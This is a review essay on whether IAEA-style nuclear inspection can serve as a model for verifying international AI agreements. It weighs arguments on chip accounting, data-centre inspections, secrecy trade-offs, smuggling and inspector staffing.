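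Baker argued that states might disclose where their data centres are, even if reluctantly, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By his rough calculations, inspections would directly cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Inspectors do not yet have legal authority to carry them out, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. He therefore recommended starting with a limited system that states could expand quickly, and developing ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets. Much of his case depends on those methods, which were still unfinished in 2026.

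Afina and Lewis (2023), two researchers at the Chatham House think tank, rejected the comparison within months. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, they argued that nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is essentially software and hard or impossible to contain. They also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. They preferred governance models such as the US Food and Drug Administration for approving products and the UN's climate panel for assembling evidence.

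Afina and Lewis are right about weights, but they acknowledge that training can require supercomputers, and Baker's inspectors would check chips. Their point about traces is harder to answer. Unlike an enrichment plant, a secret data centre leaves no telltale dust, so inspectors would have to look for its power supply, heat and construction, and could never be sure that a state's declaration was complete.

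Horowitz and Kahn (2025) address the argument about chips in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They accept that computing power is the nearest thing AI has to plutonium, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. They also accept that TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have already moved chips to China despite the controls, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If freely available models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, few people will need a large stock of restricted chips.

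Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same supply chain. He writes that there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers, so chips should be easier to monitor than nuclear material. He imagines inspectors who make sure that chips aren't going missing and that nobody is carrying weights out on thumb drives. Ordinary accounting could check for missing chips, but checking that nobody takes weights out would need searches and access controls.

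Smuggling is weaker evidence against inspection than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. The alleged dummies got past auditors who apparently never asked for a working server, so a better inspection might have found them. Horowitz and Kahn have a stronger point about substitution, since even a complete account of chips and chip-hours would become less informative each year if dangerous models needed fewer chips. Brundage's claim is also limited to the largest projects. He thinks inspectors could follow the ten biggest data centres but would find the top thousand much harder. He adds that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, so a trusted inspector may be necessary but not sufficient.

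*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, setting aside whether to create such an agency for AI. Krawec complains that critics usually dismiss the comparison in general terms, although several of the tools do not depend on radioactive material. She gives her highest rating to a public database of news, research papers and shipping information, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating.

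Of the three tools she discusses in detail, material accountancy fares worst. She proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", equivalent to a nuclear plant's physical inventory listing, that would list a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility low, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. That obstacle is political. The accounting itself would work, because it counts hardware and not the model weights. The body would also need records of deliveries and removals, since an inventory is only one term of a material balance.

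Daley objects that the political and technical problems make each other worse. To check a training run, inspectors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this they could also learn how fast a rival can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. The rival therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle, because analysts who can use it to detect cheating from small amounts of data can also use it to extract secrets.

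Baker would answer with inspection methods that protect secrets. Daley wants these too, and asks for monitoring that lets the inspected party verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. But he notes that recent work has demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks of secrets in only six limited tasks, which is far from proof that it would work against a hostile state. He also doubts that measurement alone can determine how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither country derived its number from seismology.

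Daley still considers large training runs a reasonable thing to monitor for now, because they need chips, power and coordination and produce evidence before the model is finished. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and recommend a new AI inspectorate instead of extra duties for the IAEA. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, and unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse a powerful state. Andersson Sundén and her colleagues expect trouble with staffing, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

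Speed is a problem for all these plans. Daley warns that if an inspectorate finds a forbidden run only after somebody has trained the model and copied it, the finding comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants governments and companies to begin joint tests before they negotiate a treaty, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, and he does not think AI inspectors have that long.
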